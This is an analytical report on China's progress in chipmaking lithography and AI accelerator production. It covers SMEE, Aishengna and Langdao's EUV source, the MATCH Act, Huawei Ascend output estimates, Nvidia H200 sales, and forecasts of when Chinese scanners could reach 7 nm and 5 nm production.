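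Langdao Silex, a start-up that grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair in the autumn of 2026. Chinese suppliers provided a claimed 90% of its components. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) lists a 1,000 W laser, more than 15 W of EUV light and 100 hours of continuous running. Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026) reports that ASML's sources had reached 250 W of EUV light by 2018 and that the company is now working towards 1,000 W.

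Langdao's source produces about a fortieth of the power of the sources in ASML's production machines. At an efficiency of 2%, a 600 W source would need at least 30,000 W of laser power, thirty times what Langdao's prototype uses. The extra heat and tin debris would make it harder to keep the source stable and its collecting mirror clean. At 5.5%, the same output would need about 11,000 W, before losses. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that even a good source would be only one part of a scanner.

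A Tsinghua group wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator 100 to 150 metres in circumference instead of tin plasma. The group has reportedly received money for a test site near Beijing, but this remains an academic project.

### How good the evidence is

Few of these claims rest on evidence that outsiders have been able to examine. The table lists them roughly from strongest evidence to weakest.

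| Claim | Best public evidence |
|---|---|
| SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips with ASML's machines | teardowns of chips on sale |
| SMEE makes usable i-line machines | sales to customers |
| SMEE can build a KrF scanner with 15 nm overlay | a government contract |
| SMIC has tested a Chinese immersion scanner | anonymous sources |
| Aishengna is building immersion scanners | anonymous sources |
| The Shenzhen prototype makes EUV light | anonymous sources |
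| SMEE's chipmaking scanners have over 90% Chinese key parts | company statement |
| Langdao's source produces over 15 W | company specification |
| A Chinese immersion or EUV machine has made chips for sale | none |

Companies have reasons to exaggerate. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the Korean EUV specialist Ahn Jin-ho suggests that China publicizes prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, adds that people running state-funded projects have to show results and want more money. Ahn recalls that China announced an ArF machine some years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. It is also uncertain whether Langdao displayed the same model that its specifications describe, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV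 Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026).

The people running the two most important projects have tried to hide them. Aishengna has announced nothing, and the Shenzhen engineers used false names. Leaks about these projects therefore deserve more weight than a stand at a trade fair, although a government can also leak on purpose. Secrecy also means outsiders may learn of a real success late. Even a teardown of a chip on sale might not reveal which company's scanner printed it.

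### Parts, mirrors and resist

The supply of Japanese parts is the immediate constraint on Aishengna's production. Many critical components of its scanner still come from Japan, and supplier delays have limited this year's output to about five machines, according to Tom's Hardware. To make 20 in 2027, Aishengna would need either far more of these imports, which the Japanese government could restrict, or Chinese replacements that do not yet exist in quantity.

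Each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 parts, and China is furthest behind on the mirrors. *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) describes mirrors so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be under a millimetre. The German company Zeiss makes them in a subsidiary that supplies only ASML, which owns 24.9% of it. The Shenzhen researchers have struggled to obtain optics of this quality. They could build one prototype with parts salvaged from old machines, but there are not enough of those machines to supply a production line.

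A factory cannot print chips without resist. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the resist used in immersion lithography, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). The AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for KrF resist and finds that Chinese firms have barely begun research on EUV resist. A scanner with only Chinese parts would therefore still depend on Japanese chemicals, and a factory can't stockpile many years' supply because resist deteriorates in storage.

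Aishengna's customers also have less experience than ASML's had. TSMC, Intel and Samsung made the most advanced chips when they helped ASML develop EUV, and a TSMC manager described TSMC's and ASML's engineers as one team. SMIC's yields on advanced chips are already low, so its engineers may find it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the new scanner or from another manufacturing step.

### The rest of the factory

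Lithography is the weakest part of China's otherwise fast-growing chip equipment industry. Domestic toolmakers accounted for 35% of Chinese chip factories' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Chinese semiconductor industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Their share was above 40% in etching and in thin-film deposition, 25% in measurement tools and 18% in lithography.

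The lithography figure makes Chinese toolmakers look more advanced than they are, since most of it consists of machines for older chips and packaging. In immersion lithography, ASML had 98.7% of the world market in 2024 and Nikon had the rest. The overall figure of 35% may also be too high. The congressional staff paper on Made in China 2025 put the domestic share at 16% in late 2024. The share is very unlikely to have doubled in a year, so the two sources probably measure different things.

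Naura, a Chinese company that makes etching and deposition tools, took in 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. It is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment and has started to develop lithography machines. Better Chinese tools for the other steps in chipmaking make it easier to keep a factory running under an embargo, but they do not reduce the number of lithography machines it needs.

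### The MATCH Act and servicing

The MATCH Act is a pending American bill on chipmaking machines. As introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, it would ban sales of immersion scanners to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC and end the servicing of machines they already own. The services covered include repairs, software updates and training (Faisal 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington applied its own controls to their equipment.

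The House Foreign Affairs Committee has advanced a version of the bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiators have since softened its servicing ban, but the bill is still not law and may slip into 2027, IO+ reported. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called it "disproportionate and unacceptable" and is taking his objections directly to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

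*The Lithography Loophole*, from the Washington think tank AEI, also recommends restricting service, along with a presumption against any lithography exports to China. Chiu thinks existing US rules allow Washington to act. He argues that continued servicing speeds up the development of Chinese scanners, which is plausible because engineers have to test a new scanner in a working factory, where the rest of the lithography runs on ASML's machines.

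Chinese chipmakers are already preparing for a ban by hiring third-party engineers and buying spare parts on the grey market. In the short run, a strict ban would probably reduce China's capacity by far more than a few new scanners could replace. Over a longer period, it could help Aishengna, much as the embargo on YMTC helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools.

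## How many AI accelerators China can make

SMIC's existing scanners can already print more AI logic dies than Huawei can turn into finished chips, because Huawei doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The shortage will probably last several years. Chinese developers can also use foreign-made chips by importing Nvidia's products, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

### Counting the parts

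Huawei doesn't publish how many accelerators it makes, so analysts work out the number from the supply of logic dies, memory and packaging. The scarcest of the three sets the limit:

chips = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies / dies per chip, good memory / memory per chip, packaging capacity)

Analysts can start from published accounts when they estimate how many chips TSMC makes for its customers. Epoch AI estimates wafer output for its data on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. TSMC earned about $8 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, so it sold about 400,000 at $20,000 each. Huawei and SMIC disclose much less, so estimates for China rely on teardowns, reports of factory capacity and assumptions about yield.

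Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JPMorgan estimate that SMIC and its partners need eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip. TSMC needs about three months for a similar process. Capacity that opens in China late in one year therefore adds mostly to the next year's output.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up its sources of memory. The result is 1.5 million Ascend chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents.

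| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower Chinese memory, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, where the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100. The 910C, Huawei's main chip of 2025, doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares it in 16-bit arithmetic, where it is about 0.8 times as fast as an H100. As a result, the 910C counts for more than its successor, the Ascend 950.

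Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia thus makes 3.9 times as many chips, and each has on average 6.6 times the computing power:

3.9 × 6.6 ≈ 26

Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the company's output is only 6% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese designers produce, so the whole country's output would be about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's.

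The estimate for Huawei may be somewhat high, for two reasons. Downing found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, so the figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic for 2026. Huawei's revenue forecast also seems low for 1.5 million chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects $12 billion from AI processors this year, or $8,000 per chip, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT. But most Ascends may be much cheaper, or customers may pay for some of them in 2027.

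### SMIC has logic to spare

Until recently, Huawei got many of its logic dies from TSMC, in violation of American rules. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, puts the total at more than 2.9 million. Huawei bought the wafers through another company, Sophgo, for about $500 million, according to Epoch AI. Each Huawei 910C accelerator contains two dies, so the stock could have supplied up to 1.45 million accelerators. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by about mid-2026.

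The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or better by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer fits about 140 dies of 400 mm², the size used in the Ascend 950. If 45% of them work, as in the earlier illustration of yield, each wafer supplies 63 good dies, enough for about 31 two-die chips. Huawei would then need fewer than 3,000 wafers a month, or about 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity, to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate.

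SMIC's true yield and capacity may both be lower. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting capacity of only about 20,000. With that capacity and a yield of 20%, the Ascend 950 would take up nearly a third of SMIC's advanced production. Huawei could probably get that share, but SMIC would have to make fewer phone processors, which are more profitable because their dies are smaller.

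SMIC's process also limits what each die can do. Its N+3 process, which Huawei uses for the 950, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20% denser, but TSMC is also improving its processes, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's density advantage to stay at roughly two to one until 2030.

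### Where the memory comes from

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in the month between the rules' announcement and enforcement, according to Patel and colleagues.

Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei. At 16 gigabytes (GB) each, that gave the company about 166 million GB. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 122 million GB, counting the memory lost when a fifth of its packages failed. At the same failure rate, the remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, which need 128 GB each.

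The 430,000 in the table also include HBM smuggled in 2025, enough for an estimated 150,000 chips. This estimate is speculative. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, reported unusually high revenue, and Epoch AI assumes the excess came from selling restricted memory at $15 per GB. Patel and colleagues believed this channel had closed by September 2025 but did not rule out others.

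Huawei avoided the HBM shortage for half of its chips by designing the 950PR to work with slower memory. Tom's Hardware follows Huawei in calling this memory HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. This would also explain why the 950PR's bandwidth, the rate at which it can read its memory, is 1.6 terabytes (TB) a second, half that of the 910C.

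Low memory bandwidth slows a language model less when it reads a prompt than when it writes an answer. While reading the prompt, a stage called prefill, the model processes many words at once and does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it takes from memory. It then produces its answer one piece at a time, a stage called decode, and has to go through much of the chip's memory again for every piece. The 950PR needs 0.08 seconds to read all of its 128 GB once, while the 950DT reads 144 GB in 0.036 seconds. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

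### Chinese HBM alone

The foreign stockpile should run out this year, so Huawei's future output depends mostly on Chinese memory. Epoch AI therefore also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM only. In 2026 that is the 240,000 chips in the table, or about 120,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia's output. The gap has two parts, which multiply:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
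|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

The gap in usable HBM shrinks because Chinese production is growing from almost nothing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that its yields will improve. It also assumes that Huawei's share of this memory will fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that XMC, a smaller memory maker, will produce a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

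Nvidia is getting more computing power out of each gigabyte of memory. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion operations a second in 4-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's current B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion. Nvidia's Rubin chip should reach 35 quadrillion, 17.5 times as many as the 950. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but the 970, due in late 2028, will only come close to the B200 that Nvidia introduced in late 2024.

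Huawei can't get these two doublings from SMIC's process. If density rises by 20%, a fourfold gain takes about 3.3 times as much silicon per chip, unless the design improves. Huawei therefore needs bigger dies or more of them in each package, and either would make it harder to keep yields up.

Epoch AI concludes that the main constraint begins to shift from memory to chip performance by 2028. But in its figures, memory is still the slightly larger constraint that year, with an 11-fold difference compared with a ninefold difference in chip performance. The ninefold difference also depends partly on how much memory Nvidia chooses to put on each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will give its 2028 chip, Rubin Ultra, 256 GB instead of the 1 TB in early reports, because Nvidia is short of HBM too. Huawei could also pair less memory with each logic die, but it would then need more logic dies,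 and SMIC's wafer output might become the constraint.

On this estimate, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as its domestic suppliers provided, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also considers a case much more favourable to China, in which Chinese memory makers process 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Some analysts expect only 1.4 million wafers a month. In Epoch's case, Chinese HBM production would be 18 times its level at the end of 2026, and Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

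This calculation assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, and that each has 384 GB of memory and eight times the computing power of a 950. Huawei has published no specifications for the 980. Each chip would count as about four H100s, so Huawei would need 3 to 4.5 million 980s.

The scenario includes limits on memory but not on logic, which might also be scarce at that level of output. If most of the 980's extra power came from more silicon, Huawei would need some 50,000 to 80,000 SMIC wafers a month at a 45% yield. The upper figure equals the entire advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2027. SMIC reportedly hopes to reach 500,000 wafers a month by 2030, but that would require many more immersion scanners. Domestic lithography has little effect on Huawei's output in 2026 but could have a large one by 2030 if the memory shortage eases.

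### Larger systems and better software

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips over its fastest network. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192. But CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system, according to Tom's Hardware.

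Nvidia's and Huawei's numbers of linked chips are not directly comparable. In Nvidia's system, every chip can exchange data with any other at full speed, even when all do so at once. Huawei can't build such a network for 8,192 chips. It puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in a system, and data going from one end of the system to the other may have to wait on shared links.

This arrangement works better for models made up of hundreds of "experts", small networks of which only a few work on each word. Many large models are built this way. Developers can spread the experts over many Ascends, so that each chip stores and runs fewer of them. The chips exchange only tiny messages, so limited bandwidth between them matters less. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well this works. Larger systems also don't increase the number of chips, and all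 the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would fill only 39 SuperPoDs.

Software probably offers more room for improvement. On the same Nvidia hardware, one popular program for running models produced nearly five times as much text per second as another. Huawei's software, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but never completed a training run on them and went back to Nvidia.

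DeepSeek had more success running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training them. It released V4 in April 2026 after adapting the model to these chips, and it uses them for its own service. Huawei learns from such work where its software is slow, much as Nvidia has benefited from American AI companies' complaints. H100-equivalents measure theoretical arithmetic speed, so they would not reflect any gain from better software, and they probably overstate what Huawei's chips can do now.

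### Stacking logic

Huawei also plans to stack one layer of logic on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. Its 2026 phone chip is the first to use the method, though only in part of the die. Huawei reports that transistor density rose by 54%, and that the chip can either use 41% less power or run 13% faster.

AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. If 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, the yield formula implies that only about 12% of 800 mm² AI dies would work at the same defect rate. If dies were paired at random, 49% of the phone stacks would work, compared with less than 2% of the AI stacks. Huawei could improve the yield by using smaller dies or by joining only dies that have passed a test, although half of a folded circuit is probably hard to test by itself.

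Stacking may help Huawei get past the limits of its lithography, and China has some advantages in it. Its packaging companies are experienced, YMTC already bonds memory wafers in volume, and American export controls do not cover most of the bonding machines. But Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a TSMC process nearly twice as dense as SMIC's.

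### Why the estimates differ

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026 from 805,000 chips. They thought the Chinese memory maker CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million chips if its HBM supply were unlimited.

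Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM is almost the same, partly by coincidence. The version of the 950DT it expects Huawei to make in 2026 needs only four HBM stacks per chip, so 240,000 chips would need about a million stacks.

The totals differ mainly because of Huawei's 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues mentioned this alternative but considered it unsuitable for leading models. Huawei then designed the chip, and Chinese cloud companies ordered it in large numbers. Epoch AI also estimates that more foreign HBM will be left over for 2026. Both groups agree that HBM is scarcer than logic. If chips without HBM turn out to be of little use for advanced AI, the lower forecast will be more accurate.

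Another forecast from early 2026 put the total number of AI chips China would acquire, whether made at home or abroad, at 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. Legally imported Nvidia H200s would make up about 60% and Huawei's chips about 25%, with the rest coming from smuggling and from Ascends made illegally abroad. If a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, Huawei's share was about 200,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate and close to what Patel and colleagues thought Chinese HBM could support. The H200 share was nearly 500,000 chips, which turned out to be wrong.

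### What happened to the H200

The Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 it had approved about ten companies. But the Chinese government wanted these companies to buy Chinese chips. It told them to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, while the American licences required them to use the H200 only inside China. Nvidia had not shipped any H200s under the new licences when Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that its share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero".

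Huang's "zero" was correct in the spring but out of date by August, because deliveries had begun in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent received roughly 10,000 H200s each, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In August Nvidia said sales of the chip to China were less than 1% of its data-centre revenue for the previous quarter, as 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported. Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, but Nvidia then stopped shipping and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

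Far more H200s got as far as Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 are in storage there. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost $18 billion. Nvidia's sales to China since the spring would cover at most 110,000 chips at that price, so Nvidia or its partners must still own most of the chips in storage. Some of those 110,000 may be in Hong Kong too, since American rules count it as part of China.

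The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100, with more memory, so legal imports of H200s added at most about an eighth as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. In the early forecast, they were to add more than twice as much as Huawei. If Beijing released the chips held in Hong Kong, China would almost immediately gain computing power equal to two-thirds of Huawei's yearly output. Holding them back protects Huawei's home market, much as Beijing once protected Chinese battery makers, but it badly hurts China's own AI developers.

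Chinese companies have also ordered weaker Nvidia chips that need no special licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to AsiaOne. That is four times the number of 950PRs that Huawei plans to make this year, though it is unclear how many Nvidia will deliver or Beijing will allow in.

### Smuggled and rented computing

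Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled accelerators. In the early-2026 forecast, they and Ascends made illegally abroad made up about 15% of what China would acquire, or some 120,000 H100-equivalents. Prices suggest supply is well short of demand. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. Sellers were asking over 20 million yuan for a server with the newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell in China.

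Renting is probably a much larger source of computing power. A Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing a chip. In the early forecast, one cluster that ByteDance rents from Oracle in Southeast Asia would reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That would be over 600,000 H100-equivalents, or about 70% of Huawei's output for the year.

Nvidia's expected losses from the new American rule on remote access give a rough idea of total Chinese demand. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 to 62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That is 10 to 14% of Nvidia's current annual rate. The same share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 would be 2.3 to 3.3 million H100-equivalents, about three times what Huawei makes.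 This probably overstates Chinese demand, because the rule also requires licences for many buyers in five countries who may have no Chinese customers.

According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, so most of the effect will come in 2027. Chinese developers could then lose more computing power abroad than Huawei can add at home, which would give Beijing a stronger reason to release the H200s in Hong Kong.

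## Forecasts of when China will have its own advanced lithography

Chinese factories currently need ASML's scanners to expand their output of advanced chips. Forecasts of when Chinese machines could replace them range from 2030 to the mid-2040s. The range is so wide partly because some forecasts predict when a machine will work in a laboratory, others when one will be on sale, and others when many machines will be exposing thousands of wafers a week at a useful yield. Only the last would add much to China's computing power, and ASML reached that stage more than a decade after the first demonstration.

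### Counting from ASML's history

Low, Turner and Dean made the most explicit forecast, which the AI Futures Project published in June 2026. They predict when Chinese immersion DUV machines that can make 7 nm chips, and Chinese EUV machines that can make 5 nm chips, will enter large-scale commercial use. For each milestone, they take the year China reached a given starting point and add the time the leaders needed to get from that point to the milestone.

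Their industry method counts from the start of a whole development effort. The research consortium EUV LLC began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and TSMC first used ASML's machines for commercial 5 nm production in 2020, 23 years later. China made domestic EUV a goal in 2015, in Made in China 2025, and adding 23 years gives a forecast of 2038. If serious work began only in 2021, when Huawei took a central role, the forecast is 2044.

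The paper's product method matches China's best machine, the Shenzhen EUV prototype of 2025, with its equivalent in ASML's history, the demonstration tools shipped from 2006 to 2008. ASML then needed 12 to 14 years to reach commercial 5 nm production, so at the same pace China would get there between 2037 and 2039.

| Milestone and method | Leaders' interval | China's starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
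| DUV, industry | 1988 to 2018, 30 years | 2002, SMEE founded | 2032 |
| DUV, industry | 1991 to 2018, 27 years | 2011, SMEE's first KrF machine | 2038 |
| DUV, product | 2007 to 2015, 8 years | 2025, immersion prototype | 2033 |
| DUV, product | 2007 to 2018, 11 years | 2025, immersion prototype | 2036 |
| EUV, industry | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2015, national goal | 2038 |
| EUV, industry | 1997 to 2020, 23 years | 2021, Huawei's entry | 2044 |
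| EUV, product | 2008 to 2020, 12 years | 2025, EUV prototype | 2037 |
| EUV, product | 2006 to 2020, 14 years | 2025, EUV prototype | 2039 |

The DUV intervals end either in 2015, when ASML introduced a scanner capable of 7 nm, or in 2018, when TSMC began making 7 nm chips commercially. The midpoints are about 2035 for DUV by either method, and 2041 or 2038 for EUV, depending on the method. The AI Futures Project treats these as base rates to be adjusted for China's circumstances, and thinks anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs strong justification.

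### Problems with a single precedent

The industry method partly measures how fast the chip market moved. For most of the 30 years from 1988 to 2018, toolmakers built machines for chips much coarser than 7 nm because that was what their customers wanted. A country that knows it needs 7 nm chips could go faster, but SMEE has gone slower than the industry did. SMEE is now 24 years old. By 2012, 24 years after the first DUV research tool, ASML had been shipping immersion scanners for eight years.

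The product method depends on matching the Chinese scanner, whose details are unpublished, to the right ASML machine. François-Xavier Bouvignies, an analyst at the bank UBS, thinks China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. If China took as long as ASML did from that point, counting from his note of September 2026, it would have 7 nm-capable DUV between 2037 and 2040. If the scanner instead matched ASML's design of 2008, as the Financial Times reported, the range would be five years earlier, 2032 to 2035.

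Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV but gave up, so ASML's history shows how long success takes but not how likely it is. Allowing for the chance of failure makes the forecast later. If China has a 70% chance of ever succeeding, it reaches an even chance by the date when 71% (0.5 / 0.7) of successful attempts would have finished, rather than 50%. This correction is probably small, because Nikon and Canon had to sell at a profit against a rival that was ahead of them, whereas a Chinese machine only has to be better than no machine, and the state can pay for it indefinitely.

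### Advantages and handicaps of following

Chinese engineers can skip the designs that ASML tried and dropped, and they can hire people who have built the machines. In 2021 the American research centre CSET surveyed seven industry experts, who rated skilled people as China's most important need in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. They also estimated when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, but that wording is too vague to compare with later forecasts. The survey also predates the broad controls of 2022 and news of the Shenzhen prototype.

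The Shenzhen engineers' account and SMIC's history both support the experts' view of talent. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong Song, came from TSMC and Samsung with a group of engineers and turned the company into a serious competitor. Theft is another way to acquire expertise. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, the AI Futures Project notes, and a former ASML employee took secrets to China, although ASML did not consider the loss material.

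China's effort also has more money and demand than ASML's had. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they would invest in EUV, and for years nobody knew whether it would be profitable. Chinese suppliers can rely on state money and a guaranteed customer. ASML's first EUV buyers wanted tens of machines a year, mostly to make phone chips, while Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 a year for AI.

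The main handicap is the supply chain. ASML buys from about 5,100 companies, and the most important of them, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, led their fields before EUV existed. Many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. A scanner is ready only when its slowest part is ready, so even good odds on every part can mean poor odds on the machine. If ten critical parts each had an independent 90% chance of being ready by 2035, the chance of having all ten would be

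0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

The chances are not independent, because more money or a successful theft could help with several parts at once. But the calculation shows why a good light source is weak evidence of when a complete machine will be ready.

Chinese toolmakers' customers are also much smaller than the ones that helped ASML. TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought shares in ASML to keep its EUV work going. SMIC's revenue was $8 billion in 2024, against TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. SMIC also has fewer advanced tools for the other steps in chipmaking, because export controls cover many of those too. Without those tools, engineers may struggle to test an EUV machine at 5 nm even if the machine works.

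### AI as an accelerator of chip research

AI could speed up the work, an effect that ASML's history does not reflect. Coding agents can already help write the millions of lines of code that an EUV machine runs on. Software also corrects the patterns on masks and interprets measurements of the wafer. The AI Futures Project expects stronger systems to reduce the need for physical tests by improving simulations, and perhaps to plan experiments and run automated laboratories. It leaves AI out of the base rates and calls the size of the effect a large source of uncertainty.

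A simple formula gives a sense of the limits. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged,

new time = old time × (1 − f + f / k).

If software, design and analysis take 40% of the 13 years that the product method gives for EUV, and AI does this part ten times faster, the project would take 13 × 0.64, or about 8 years, and finish in 2033. Infinitely fast AI would save only another six months, because engineers would still have to polish mirrors, run lasers until they fail and wait for test wafers. The share of the work that AI speeds up, f, is therefore a more important unknown than the size of the speedup, and automated laboratories could raise f. The 40% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the true share at ASML.

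AI may help China build an EUV machine sooner without narrowing ASML's lead, because it also helps ASML. But China cannot buy EUV machines at all, so even one that is many years out of date would be a large gain.

### What the July 2026 news changed

A month after the forecast appeared, The Information reported that a state-backed company was making immersion scanners. These are 28 nm-class tools that, according to DIGITIMES, are entering tests in factories, whereas the AI Futures Project had predicted large-scale use at 7 nm. The news therefore does not contradict the forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented it as an embarrassment for the forecasters. They already knew of a plan to mass-produce a 28 nm scanner as early as 2027, and they based their DUV dates on its prototype. ASML reached a stage comparable to that prototype eight years before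 it had a scanner good enough for 7 nm chips and 11 years before TSMC began making such chips commercially.

The news is still mild evidence for an earlier date, because production began some months ahead of the reported plan and the intended customers are large chipmakers that can run the machines on real wafers. A repeat order from a factory would be better evidence. Large numbers of 7 nm chips made with Chinese scanners before 2032 would refute the forecast, but their absence in 2030 would fit either view.

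A group of Chinese academics and executives, including managers from Naura and YMTC, has proposed national targets for 2030 that are close to the forecast. They want stable production at 14 nm and a trial run of a 7 nm line using only Chinese equipment. China has missed its earlier lithography targets. Even if it met the new ones, large-scale use at 7 nm would probably come in the early 2030s.

### How other forecasters differ

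Several forecasters expect domestic immersion DUV much sooner, but most don't require it to reach 7 nm. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, said in March 2026 that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV by 2030. He guessed, as "a shot in the dark", that it might then make about 100 machines a year. Tom's Hardware reports that mass production of Chinese immersion scanners may be two to five years away, between 2028 and 2031. On Metaculus, a website that pools volunteers' predictions, forecasters in late 2025 gave an 80% chance that a Chinese immersion machine would be in volume production somewhere before 2028 (shown beside DerMannOhneEigenschaften's *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?*, 2023). A factory making 28 nm chips for cars could satisfy any of these predictions, so they are all compatible with a date of 2035 for 7 nm.

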